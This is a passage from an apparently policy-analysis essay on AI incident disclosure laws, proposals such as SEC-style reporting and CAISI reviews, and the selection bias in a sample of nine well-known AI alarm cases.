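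| The Illinois bill | Outside auditors, yearly from 2028 | Anything the auditors miss |
| EU AI Act | Authorities, through reports of serious incidents | The authorities' reports need not reach the public |
| US securities law | Investors | Harms that cost the company little |

Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* gives the start date of the Illinois audits and adds that OpenAI endorsed the bill after opposing similar ones. Binding duties are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union had binding general AI law in all four areas examined, including the reporting of serious incidents.

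Whistleblower protection raises the chance of discovery, and fines raise the cost of being found out. But a duty to report incidents would not by itself cover the biological example, because nobody has yet been hurt. Covering it would take a duty to hand over risk assessments, or inspectors inside the company. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes extending investor protection, with reports of AI incidents modelled on the 2023 American rule for cyberattacks. This would suit OpenAI and Anthropic once they are listed, but the duty would still be to investors, who may not care about a danger to everybody else.

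Some evidence suggests that compulsory disclosure works. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a finding that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company has already disclosed the risk, which would give companies a financial reason to disclose risks early.

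Officials can also make disclosure less risky for developers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI, partly because it is well placed to keep cooperating with developers, and adding reporting rules through legislation later. But a voluntary review can't make a developer reveal a problem, and Fable 5 had been through a government review before officials shut it down. Before reporting a moderate problem, developers would need some assurance that officials won't overreact.

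### The alarms nobody remembers

The known cases may be unrepresentative because of fame as well as secrecy. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, about 1,000 times the number of cases here. Incidents aren't the same as demonstrations, but many alarming tests also came out in those years and had no recorded effect. A case usually becomes famous because something followed it, such as a crash in a share price, a hearing or a recall. Studying famous cases therefore makes side effects look more common than they are.

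The same selection can also leave out good results. When researchers report a weakness privately and the company fixes it, the episode is easily forgotten. Some alarms that led to laws suited to the harm are missing too. The Future of Privacy Forum connects the growing interest in chatbot bills with court cases and incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged suicidal thoughts in young people. New York's law requires such chatbots to direct users to crisis services, which addresses that harm quite directly. Chatbots became the most active area of state AI law in 2026, but none of the nine cases is about them. Including them would make policy displacement look less common.

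The boom distorts the evidence on investment even more. Anthropic's reported valuation rose in every deal between March 2025 and May 2026, so a date picked at random in that period would also have come before a rise, even with no alarm nearby. Only GPT-2 clearly predates the boom, and one case isn't enough to tell how alarms affect investment in normal times.

The nine cases are also not independent. Anthropic is central to all of the last four, one of them jointly with OpenAI, and several of its senior people had worked on the announcement of GPT-2. Officials recalled Fable 5 partly because of what Anthropic had told them about Mythos. Much of the recent evidence is therefore about one company, and it may not apply to others if Anthropic is unusual in how it warns people or how fast it grows.

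A fairer sample would follow a rule fixed in advance, such as including every system card the five largest developers published over three years, even the unremarkable ones. Researchers could then record what each card disclosed before looking at funding, press coverage and bills. They would still miss anything the companies had left out.
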